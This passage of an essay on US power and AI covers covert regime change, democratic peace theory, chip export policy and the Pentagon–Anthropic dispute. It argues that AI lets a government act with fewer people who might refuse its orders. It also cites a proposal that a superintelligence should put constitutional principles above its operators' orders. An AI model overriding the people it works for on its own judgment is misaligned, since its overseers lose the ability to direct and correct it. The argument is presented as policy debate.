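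Eight weeks later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. Israel reportedly carried out the strike that killed him with help from American intelligence (Dawn, *Are the US attacks on Iran legal?*). The Security Council had authorised neither operation. Without its approval, a state may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

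Both operations have defenders. Most independent observers thought that Maduro had stolen the 2024 election. Berg (2026), in *Maduro Captured*, calls the raid a tactical victory for the United States, the region and Venezuelans, but concedes that it is too early to know whether democracy will return. *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, published by Jewish Virtual Library, defends the legality of the attack on Iran by citing years of attacks by Iran and its proxies on Americans and Israelis. But the human rights lawyer Gissou Nia told Deutsche Welle (2026) that most international lawyers would see no legal justification for the attack, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, condemned it as a grave threat to peace.

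Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, argues that these operations differ from Iraq because Washington no longer pretends to comply with the law. This is slightly overstated, since American officials called the boat strikes law enforcement and sent the Security Council a legal explanation for the June 2025 bombing of Iran. But the United States clearly puts less effort into legal justification than it did in 2003, when it spent months seeking a second Security Council resolution. That attempt failed, but it at least showed other governments that the United States wanted their approval.

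China immediately condemned the raid on Caracas as a "blatant use of force against a sovereign state" (quoted in ChinaFile's *How Will China Respond to Maduro's Capture?*, 2026). In October the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was still calling it an unprecedented Western gamble, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Maduro's Kidnapping Unprecedented Western Gamble*, 2026). Neither country went to war for Maduro or for Iran, and Russia had itself tried to overthrow Ukraine's government in 2022. Britain and Spain took a greater risk by limiting American use of their bases for the attack on Iran, since this could start a quarrel with an ally that helps to defend them.

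It is too early to look for new doctrines or weapons programmes, which take years to appear. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) warns that other countries may treat the attacks as precedents. ChinaFile asked whether the raid had changed China's thinking about Taiwan. Press's theory implies that it should not have, because a war over Taiwan would depend on the forces in the western Pacific and how much each side cared about the island.

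Trump told a rally in Florida in October that he would turn to Cuba once the conflict with Iran was settled (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Vows to Turn to Cuba Once Iran Conflict Is Settled*). Thirty years earlier, Kristol and Kagan had named Iran, Cuba and China as candidates for regime change. Unlike Iran and Cuba, China can deter an attack with nuclear weapons, though Aschenbrenner expects that superintelligence will one day be able to disable them.

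## Do democratic institutions restrain a powerful state abroad?

Every American president who ordered these wars had won an election, and most of the governments they attacked were dictatorships. This fits the best-known finding about democracies and war, which political scientists call the democratic peace: democracies fight many wars but hardly ever fight each other. Supporters of a democratic lead in AI could cite it to argue that a democracy's own institutions would restrain it even when no other country could.

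### How democracy might prevent war

One explanation for the democratic peace is public accountability. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens would hesitate to start a war if their consent were needed, because they would have to fight and pay for it. Another is shared norms. Michael Doyle, who revived Kant's idea in the 1980s, thought liberal states respect each other's independence for the same reason they respect individual rights. A third is open debate. A government that has to argue its case in parliament and the newspapers finds it hard to launch a surprise attack, and other governments can see how serious it is.

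Rosato rejects all three explanations in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (Rosato, 2003). He argues that democracies do not reliably trust or respect each other when their interests clash, that their leaders are not especially accountable to peace-loving voters, and that they can mobilise and attack quickly. He accepts that democracies have rarely fought each other but suspects that American power is the reason, because most of that peace has been among countries under American protection since 1945. If he is right, Kagan can give American power even more credit for the peace, but he cannot credit American democracy for it.

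Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, replies that the theory is about pairs of democracies, so much of Rosato's criticism does not apply to it. A democracy's wars against dictators, for example, are not evidence against a claim about how democracies treat each other. Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, add that under the theory democracy only makes war less likely, so a few exceptions cannot refute it.

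These are good defences of the theory, but they make it less useful to supporters of a democratic AI lead. Because the theory is about pairs of democracies, it offers no reassurance to China, Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates. At most, it suggests that a dominant United States would not go to war with countries like Canada and Japan, and it does not cover what the United States might do to them short of war.

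### Sixty-four secret attempts

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) counts 64 covert and six overt attempts by the United States to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. The United States openly used military force in the overt attempts and hid its role in the covert ones. Its covert methods included assassination plots, coups, money for political parties and weapons for rebels.

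She worked from declassified files in the National Archives and several presidential libraries, and required at least three original documents for each case. She left out some well-known suspected cases, such as the Greek coup of 1967, because she found no evidence that Washington had taken an active part. She also treated each campaign against a country as one case, so the Bay of Pigs invasion and the plots to kill Fidel Castro that followed it in the 1960s count once. Operations that stayed completely secret could be missing, though she checked her list against the CIA's internal histories and with people who had planned such missions.

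O'Rourke sorts the attempts by the kind of security Washington was seeking.

| Motive | Aim | Covert | Overt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Overthrow a rival or break up its alliance | 23 | 2 |
| Preventive | Stop a country from joining the rival's side or becoming a threat | 25 | 1 |
| Hegemonic | Keep a country in the region politically subordinate | 18 | 3 |

The covert column adds up to 66, probably because it includes two operations that Washington called off before they began.

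The United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert cases. In at least six, it tried to replace a liberal democracy with a dictatorship. It promoted democracy in about an eighth of the covert cases and half of the overt ones, which O'Rourke takes as a sign of pragmatism. American officials supported whichever local group seemed likely to share their interests, which was sometimes the majority of voters.

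The covert attempts brought an American-backed government to power 39 percent of the time, compared with about two-thirds for the overt ones. Results depended heavily on the method. Nine of 13 coup attempts succeeded, and the favoured parties won in three-quarters of the 16 election campaigns, although many of them were already ahead. Only four of 35 efforts to arm or support dissidents worked. The easiest targets were weak states, democracies and American allies. Openness made democratic allies easier to subvert, although it is supposed to reassure the United States.

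About half of the governments that came to power this way were later violently removed. Compared with similar countries that Washington had left alone, the targets were less likely to be democratic afterwards and more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing. Washington may have chosen countries that were already likely to have these problems, although O'Rourke matched the countries on how prone they were to conflict.

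### Helping the right side win

The United States has tried to influence elections in some of its closest democratic allies. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, counted every case he could find from 1946 to 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) took costly steps to help one side win a foreign national election. He found 81 American interventions and 36 Soviet or Russian ones, which together affected about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections for national leaders held in those years. The United States intervened most often in Italy (eight times) and Japan (five).

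Levin's American total is much larger than O'Rourke's 16 election campaigns because he counts each election separately, includes public threats and promises, and continues to 2000, while her count stops in 1989. Sixty-four percent of the interventions by the two powers were covert. Their methods ranged from funding parties to drugging a candidate before a press conference in the Philippines in 1953. An intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average, enough to decide many close elections. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the dataset to 2014 and adds 37 percent more cases, some of them from the original period.

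American officials often said that they had interfered because the Soviet Union was doing so. But Levin found only seven elections in which the two powers backed opposing sides, even though he specifically checked for interference by one power wherever he found an intervention by the other. Officials may have wrongly believed that Moscow was interfering, or they may have feared the candidate regardless of what Moscow did.

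In *Commercial Imperialism?* (2013), the economists Daniel Berger, William Easterly, Nathan Nunn and Shanker Satyanath found that after the CIA secretly and successfully intervened in a country, that country bought much more from the United States but sold no more to it. The increase was greatest in goods that American firms were relatively bad at making, and foreign governments seem to have done much of the extra buying. This looks like a political favour, because cheaper trade would more naturally have increased sales of what Americans made best.

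This does not show that Washington intervened to sell goods. O'Rourke argues from the planning documents that security was the main motive and that economic explanations fit only a few cases. But whether a hegemon is benevolent depends on its effects as well as its motives. If a government bought worse or more expensive American goods because the CIA had helped it into office, its taxpayers paid something like the charge that Snidal's coercive leader collects.

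### Was Chile an exception?

Chile is the hardest case for the democratic peace. It had been a democracy for decades when Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the presidential election of September 1970. President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep him from taking office. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had said the issues were "much too important for the Chilean voters to be left to decide". The CIA encouraged a military coup and hid this from the American ambassador and the State Department. Plotters killed the head of the army, General René Schneider, who had insisted on respecting the constitution, but Allende took office. The CIA then spent millions of dollars on his opponents. In September 1973 the armed forces overthrew him, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled as a dictator until 1990. How much the American campaign contributed to the coup is still disputed.

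In *Overt Peace, Covert War?* (2010), Alexander Downes and Mary Lauren Lilley tested the main explanations of the democratic peace against the case of Chile, and concluded that the case contradicts much of what those explanations predict. Voters could not hold Nixon to account for an operation they did not know about. Congress could not debate it openly, and Nixon had kept it even from much of his own government. Shared norms are supposed to shape what leaders want, so they should have restrained Nixon even in secret, but they did not protect Allende, who had been fairly elected.

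Michael Poznansky defends a narrower version of democratic peace theory in *Stasis or Decay?* (2015). He argues that democracies respect other democracies that they expect to stay democratic, but feel free to act covertly against those they expect to decay. On this view, American officials could value democracy and still act covertly against Allende, because they feared he would turn Chile into another Cuba.

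They may well have been sincere, but O'Rourke points out that many of the leftist parties Washington opposed had committed to working within democracy, and that American officials sometimes admitted this. The choice of replacement also fits poorly with Poznansky's argument. Washington accepted military rule in Guatemala in 1954 and Brazil in 1964, whereas a government worried about the decay of democracy could be expected to insist on prompt new elections.

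Poznansky's norm also gives weaker countries little protection, because the powerful state decides which of them are about to stop being democratic. The word "democratic" can also be applied to partnerships with undemocratic states, as OpenAI did with its partnership with the Emirates.

None of this proves that being a democracy made no difference. O'Rourke lists the governments Washington tried to overthrow but not all those it might have tried to, and she explains that the second list would be hard to compile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington had 40 serious disputes with democracies and tried regime change in 8, and had 100 with autocracies and tried it in 50. The risk would then have been 20 percent for democracies and 50 percent for autocracies. Slantchev and colleagues' point about probability would hold, and democracy would have protected most of the countries that had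 it. The real figures might show a smaller difference or none.

### Does secrecy show that the norms work?

Some defenders of the democratic peace think the secrecy of US intervention in Chile supports their theory. If officials had cared nothing for democratic norms, they could have sent the marines. Instead they used a weaker method and hid it, presumably because they expected Americans to object. O'Rourke partly agrees. She finds that the United States has never openly gone to war with another democracy and that norms constrain its public conduct. But she thinks norms mostly affect how it intervenes, because leaders who want to break a norm can do so covertly.

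Washington's unwillingness to invade was still a real restraint. Covert attempts failed more often than overt ones, so some governments probably survived because of it. This restraint helped less in countries where a failed attempt led to years of fighting. In four of the six overt cases it gave way, and Washington used open force after a covert attempt had failed.

Washington hid operations not only because of democratic norms but also to avoid retaliation and a wider war with the Soviet Union. Moscow hid many of its own election interventions, though it had no free press or opposition to fear at home. One way to tell these motives apart is to look at who didn't know about an operation. When Nixon secretly bombed Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, the Cambodians and the North Vietnamese knew about the bombs, but most of Congress and the American public did not, so the secrecy can hardly have been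 aimed only at the enemy. More than 70 percent of the covert attempts in O'Rourke's data also led to public accusations against Washington at the time, so the targets often suspected American involvement that voters in the United States could not confirm.

Voters might not have objected even if they had known. According to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, an account of Levin's research, surveys show that citizens of countries such as the United States accept their own government's interference in foreign elections, even when their own country has been a target. Kant argued that citizens hesitate to go to war because they will bear the burden, but they have little reason to hesitate over an operation that costs a few million dollars and kills no Americans.

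Congress has done more than voters to restrain covert action, but usually after the damage was done. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed the operations in Chile and several assassination plots, and President Ford banned political assassination the next year. Congress also barred aid to rebels in Angola in 1976 and lifted the ban in 1985. O'Rourke lists American campaigns in Angola before and after this ban but none during it, which suggests that the ban worked.

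When Congress cut off aid to Nicaragua's Contra rebels in 1984, White House officials secretly kept them supplied, partly with money from selling arms to Iran. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales, and Congress held televised hearings. Several officials were convicted, but higher courts overturned some of the convictions and President George H. W. Bush later pardoned six people. An autocracy would probably have held no hearings, but these came after the United States had been backing the rebels for years.

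### Compared with whom?

Kagan's question applies here too, but we can only partly answer it with the data, because a count of election interventions makes a power look worse if the countries around it hold free elections. The Soviet Union interfered in fewer foreign elections than the United States did, but this doesn't show that it respected other countries more. It allowed no competitive elections in eastern Europe, and it sent tanks when its allies there tried to change course.

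The evidence about autocracies is also thinner. Levin could include the Soviet Union largely because a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled summaries of its secret files to the West. Levin found nothing comparable for China. France and Britain, both democracies, have also released less than the United States. Much of the case against American covert action comes from documents that the American government published or that Congress forced it to release, so critics who cite them rely on American democracy for their evidence.

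Cold War data may exaggerate what a dominant United States would do without a rival. Most of the offensive and preventive attempts targeted Soviet influence, so they would have no purpose if the United States had already won. The hegemonic attempts matter more for a world with one dominant power. O'Rourke traces their logic to the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which President Monroe warned European powers to stay out of the Americas, long before the Soviet Union existed. But in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of her book, Jenna Jordan doubts that these attempts form a separate category. When the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic, it feared the spread of communism there much as it did elsewhere.

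Covert interference might decline after a decisive AI victory if Jordan is right, but if O'Rourke is right, Washington would keep removing governments that challenged its position. The seizure of Nicolás Maduro in 2026, decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, fits O'Rourke's view better, though the operation was overt and China had become Venezuela's partner. Before any AI victory, the preventive motive could fully return, since each side would have reason to stop smaller countries from joining the other's AI bloc.

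### Autocratic or aggressive?

In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 reply to Amodei in Current Affairs, Nathan Robinson argues that supporters of a democratic lead focus too much on whether a country is authoritarian, which describes how it treats its own people. He thinks other countries should care more about whether it is aggressive. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. Robinson compares how the United States and China have acted abroad and concludes that the United States is much more dangerous, citing Vietnam, its record of overthrowing governments and the wars after 2001.

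Robinson's question is better than Amodei's for judging the threat to other countries, and the covert record supports asking it. But he is too generous to China when he calls it a far more rational and trustworthy actor. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but for most of that time it lacked the means to fight far from home. It has used force and threats closer by, against ships in the South China Sea and against Taiwan. Unlike the United States' record, China's mostly shows how it behaves without great power. Realists would expect a dominant China to become more aggressive too.

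Repression at home and aggression abroad are also less separate than Robinson suggests. When nobody can remove a government, fewer people can stop it from starting a war. China has also put pressure on critics who live in other countries. So the type of government still matters, though it is a poor substitute for looking at what a state has done.

### Can the checks survive the race?

American institutions are a reason to trust an American lead in AI only if they survive the effort to win it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they might not. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would then have the same advantage over other Americans, making a coup much easier. A government racing China would also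 develop the system quickly and secretly, leaving little time for oversight. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, similarly doubt that the winner of such a race could be sure of domestic stability.

The Manhattan Project gives some reason to hope that democratic institutions can withstand a secret program to build a powerful technology. It employed well over 100,000 people, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Yet American democracy survived, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under civilian control. But a president cannot use an atomic bomb to arrest opponents or read everyone's messages, while a superintelligence might help with both. The secrecy also affected people abroad, since Americans did not know the bomb existed, and so could not debate its use, until after the United States had dropped it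 on Hiroshima.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This could protect Americans fairly well, but it would do less for foreigners, because American law allows covert action abroad if the president approves it in writing and informs Congress. An AI system that obeyed American law might refuse to rig an election in Ohio but agree to help rig one in Kenya. To protect Kenyans, its developers would have to give it rules about other countries' elections.

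### Covert action with fewer people

Amodei worries that AI would free a government from relying on people who might refuse its orders, and this worry applies to covert action too. The 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion used about 1,400 Cuban exiles, and American newspapers reported on their training before they landed. According to O'Rourke, an operation large enough to overthrow a strong government is usually too large to hide.

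The operation is less likely to leak if fewer people are involved. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,400 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 25 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,400). With 50 people and a lot of AI, it is about 95 percent. This example ignores other ways of getting caught, such as traces in a hacked computer, but it suggests that a leader using AI would have less to fear from leaks.

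AI could already do some of this work. Past election interventions included writing propaganda, training campaigners and spreading damaging stories about opponents, and a language model can produce such material cheaply in almost any language. Other methods would be harder to automate. Before Chile's 1964 election, for example, American help included smuggling in frozen meat to relieve a shortage. A successful regime change also needs a local group that can govern, and propaganda will not make a handful of exiles popular. Most American-backed dissidents failed because they were weak, and AI would not necessarily change that.

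In the roundtable on O'Rourke's book, Jon Lindsay predicts that cheaper technology will lead states to attempt influence more often but gain less from it, because they will try operations they do not care enough about to see through, and their targets will resist. Rovner and colleagues also discuss why the United States kept trying even though its offensive covert operations did not succeed until 1989. Rovner suggests that leaders may gamble on operations that are unlikely to succeed if they can avoid the blame. AI could make those gambles more tempting by reducing the price of operations and the risk of exposure.

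Lindsay's prediction is plausible while many countries have good AI, since a target can use its own systems to find intruders and false stories. It is less reassuring if one country has the decisive lead that Aschenbrenner expects. The target would then have much weaker defensive tools and might never discover who had attacked it. A larger lead could therefore make covert action both more effective and easier to hide from voters.

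AI could also make oversight easier. A human conspirator can forget a conversation or shred a memo, but a government could require its AI systems to keep a permanent record of every instruction and let congressional investigators search it. The Church committee had to piece its account together years later from surviving files and reluctant witnesses. A foreign government would gain little from these records if only Americans could read them and most Americans approved of what they found. That government would be safer if Congress also banned some operations, such as secret interference in other democracies' elections, and gave investigators the power to stop them before they began.

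## How has the United States used its lead in AI so far?

Cold War operations are only indirect evidence of what the United States would do with AI. More direct evidence comes from its AI policy since October 2022, which has mainly involved deciding who may buy the chips that train and run large models. Realists would expect Washington to ration those chips in its own interest and to demand more from countries that cannot buy elsewhere. Ikenberry's theory predicts more consultation and some rules that also bind the United States.

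### Who may buy the chips

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the chip policy as a "blanket presumption of denial". The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed, under American pressure, to restrict their own equipment sales.

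Officials said the export controls were meant to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems, which would protect Taiwanese and Uyghurs as well as Americans. But three weeks before the controls began, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies like advanced chips. The same chip can help design a missile or a medicine, so we can't tell from the ban which aim mattered more. Washington did not offer to sell chips to Chinese hospitals under inspection. Such an offer would have been some evidence for the first aim, because it would have kept the chips from the army without holding back the rest of the country.

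In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the limits to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists in full.

| Tier | Countries | Access to the best AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Kenya and Poland | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 after an agreement with Washington; extra for small orders and approved data centres |
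| 3 | China, Russia and 20 others, plus Macau | Almost none |

Under the US limits on AI chip exports, India had the same basic allowance as Luxembourg. A single American company, Elon Musk's xAI, had put 100,000 such chips into one data centre in Memphis in 2024. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the capped middle tier, including Poland, a NATO ally that spends a larger share of its income on defence than the United States does. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described it as surprising that Washington would cap countries it did not regard as adversaries.

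The administration was worried that buyers in third countries would pass chips on to China, and parts of the rule fit this explanation well. Computing power in trusted and secure data centres, for example, did not count towards a country's limit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Other parts suggest a wider aim. The White House's announcement of the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Harithas (2025), an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote that the framework dictated who could import chips, how many, where they could go and under what conditions.

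The exemptions also favoured very large companies. A trusted company from a top-tier country could place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI capacity in a middle-tier country, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in Portugal, more than the country's whole basic allowance. British and Japanese companies could also apply for this status, but nearly all the companies of that size were American, so Portuguese users would have had plenty of computing power, mostly on American-owned machines.

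Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the chip export rule, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Allies and chip companies had both protested, so it is hard to tell whose objections influenced the decision. Still, the government had the power to ration chips to most of the world and gave up a plan to do so, which a simple realist account would not predict.

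### From published caps to private bargains

The administration promised a replacement but for the next 18 months mostly made separate deals. Two days after dropping the rule, Trump announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what it had previously been allowed over three years. The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let one Emirati and one Saudi company buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each, with security and reporting conditions.

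These deals gave the Gulf states far more than the Biden rule would have, and they could benefit everyone involved. But private negotiation requires each country to offer something the US government wants, whereas a published cap treats countries alike. The Emirates offered large investments in the United States. The New York Times also reported that, shortly before the chip deal, an Emirati state-backed firm had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company part-owned by the Trump family. The newspaper found no proof of an exchange, and the White House denied any connection. Realists assume that a government pursues its country's interests, so their theory would not cover a deal that served a president's private interests. Publishing the licence terms and offering them to any country with equally secure data centres would do a lot to resolve these concerns.

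The policy on sales to China changed even more. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, and in July it allowed them again. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much better chip, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the new licences to a 25 percent tariff charged when the chips first enter the United States. According to the law firm Finnegan, sellers must also certify that American customers have an adequate supply and that shipments to China and Macau stay under a 50 percent cap.

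A fee does not make the H200 safer to sell to China if the chip is dangerous there, and if it is harmless, the fee looks like the charge that Snidal's coercive leader collects. The administration did have a strategic argument for selling. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack". On a more generous reading, sales may also reduce tension and give Chinese researchers tools they want. The fee has not raised much money, and buyers can refuse to pay it if they have an alternative, even a poor one. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China built its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

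Confusion about the abandoned Biden rule meanwhile let chips through to Chinese companies outside China. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had to explain that it still required licences for such sales (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). Quartz (2026) repeated a supply-chain source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had reached these companies this way. The episode is hard to reconcile with the view that Washington has been pursuing a careful plan to hold China down.

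The replacement came on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule and restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to Chinese companies above a threshold equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might divert chips to China.

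That risk is real, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. But companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence requirement in the five countries, provided the seller reports the transaction. A French company building a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence that Amazon does not. The whole reason may be that American regulators can punish Amazon more easily. Licensing records will show how long French applicants with good security wait for their chips. If they get them as quickly as Amazon does, the rule is mainly about smuggling, but if they wait for months, it also protects American cloud companies. The official announcement (BIS, 2026) mentions both national security and "promoting the global adoption of American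 technology".

### Selling the whole package

The second of those aims comes from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Trump's opening statement calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Elsewhere the plan's language is more commercial. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, and that the United States should sell chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join its "AI alliance". An executive order issued the same day set up an export programme in which American companies offer all of these as one package and the government helps with loans and diplomacy.

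Buyers of AI could gain a great deal. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes dozens of young people in Burkina Faso learning digital skills at an American-sponsored training centre, where the lessons use American technology. Similarly, trainees from Indonesia and Laos learn about automation in China, along with the Chinese view of AI. OpenAI's country partnerships follow the same commercial logic.

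The plan is less friendly towards allies that sell to China. It recommends persuading them to copy American export controls and, if that fails, using tariffs and the rules on foreign-made chips to make them comply. A Senate proposal would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia was free to sell H200s to China while senators were proposing these limits on Dutch sales, although chipmaking machines may matter more than finished chips because they let China supply itself.

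The contracts will be the best evidence of the export programme's purpose. If a government that buys the American package would lose support by later running a French or Chinese model on the same chips, the package is designed to make leaving expensive. Otherwise, American companies have to keep earning that government's business.

The Action Plan also encouraged American companies to publish the weights of their models. OpenAI did so for two models in August 2025, its first open language models since 2019. Users benefit from these models, but a company interested only in market share might also have released them, because they were weaker than OpenAI's best model and Chinese companies were attracting many users by giving theirs away. Anthropic warns that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so withholding weights can also protect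 other countries.

### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, France and India, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that American AI would remain the "gold standard worldwide" and warned other governments against regulating American technology companies more strictly.

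A year later, in New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He also offered financing and a new branch of the Peace Corps to help poorer countries adopt American systems. This time the United States joined more than 80 countries in endorsing the summit's voluntary declaration.

The American position at the United Nations has changed between administrations. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of its new scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although it can only write reports. During his visit to the General Assembly in September 2026, Trump announced that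 US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence" (*Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026)).

American officials can reasonably argue that a global AI authority would give dictators a say and slow down useful technology. This argument is stronger against the UN than against agreements among democracies, so those agreements are a useful test. The results so far are mixed. The United States refused a non-binding text in Paris that Canada, Germany and Japan accepted. Under Biden, it had signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, but that treaty does not require governments to apply it to national security, where a dominant state could do the most harm. If the United States objected only to dictators, it could still accept binding limits on its own military AI in an agreement with other democracies, but it has not done so under Biden or Trump.

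Technical cooperation has gone better. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The United States also hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, whose members included Kenya and Singapore. The Trump administration kept the American institute but dropped "safety" from its name and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Testing models for dangerous abilities helps other countries whatever the motive, but they may trust the institute less now that it also has to resist their regulations.

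### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected partners access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but held back a general release. The model could find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help, and the partners would use it to repair their systems before others could attack them. All eleven named launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, had headquarters in the United States. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model.

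The software repairs are probably the best evidence so far that an American AI lead can benefit everyone. With the model's help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Firefox users in China and Iran get the same fixes. In Gowa's terms, the fixes are a public good, while Anthropic can ration access to the model.

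American companies wrote much of the world's most widely used software, so if Anthropic chose which organizations got access only to protect the most people, the list would still be mostly American. It would also look much like a list of Anthropic's most valuable customers and partners. To tell whether protection or commercial value guided the choices, an outsider would want to know how many foreign banks, hospitals and power companies asked for access, how long they waited and what reasons Anthropic gave. A company does not have to answer such questions from Brazil's central bank, and Brazilians cannot vote out its managers.

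Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Other governments can apply the same reasoning to Washington. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Nothing suggests that those officials used it to attack anyone, but a foreign government could not have checked whether they had.

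In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal treats the leading AI companies as geopolitical powers in their own right that could cut off weaker states during a dispute over taxes or regulation. Theories of hegemony mostly assume that the leading state controls its own lead, but in this case a company made the choice, and the government was still arguing with it in court about who was in charge.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

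Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for almost everything except mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, saying that it did not intend to do either of those things but that a supplier should not tell the military how to operate. Anthropic refused to remove the limits. At the end of February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

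The Pentagon had a respectable argument, since voters choose the government but not Anthropic, and an army cannot easily plan around a supplier's moral objections. But it could have cancelled the contract and bought from another company, and OpenAI agreed terms with it within hours. By going further, the government made the dispute look like an attempt to punish Anthropic and frighten other companies, and Segal sees it that way. He adds that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk.

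The courts partly restrained the government. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, so the company remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued. An AI company in China would have had little hope of winning even a partial victory in court against the army.

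Foreigners had little to gain from either side's position. Amodei objected to mass surveillance at home, but he said during the dispute that Anthropic supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Even if Anthropic had won completely, the Pentagon could still have used Claude to sift through intercepted messages from Germans or Indonesians. The limit on autonomous weapons would have protected some foreigners, but Amodei defended it mainly by arguing that current systems were not reliable enough, so the limit might not last.

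### What Trump and Xi agreed

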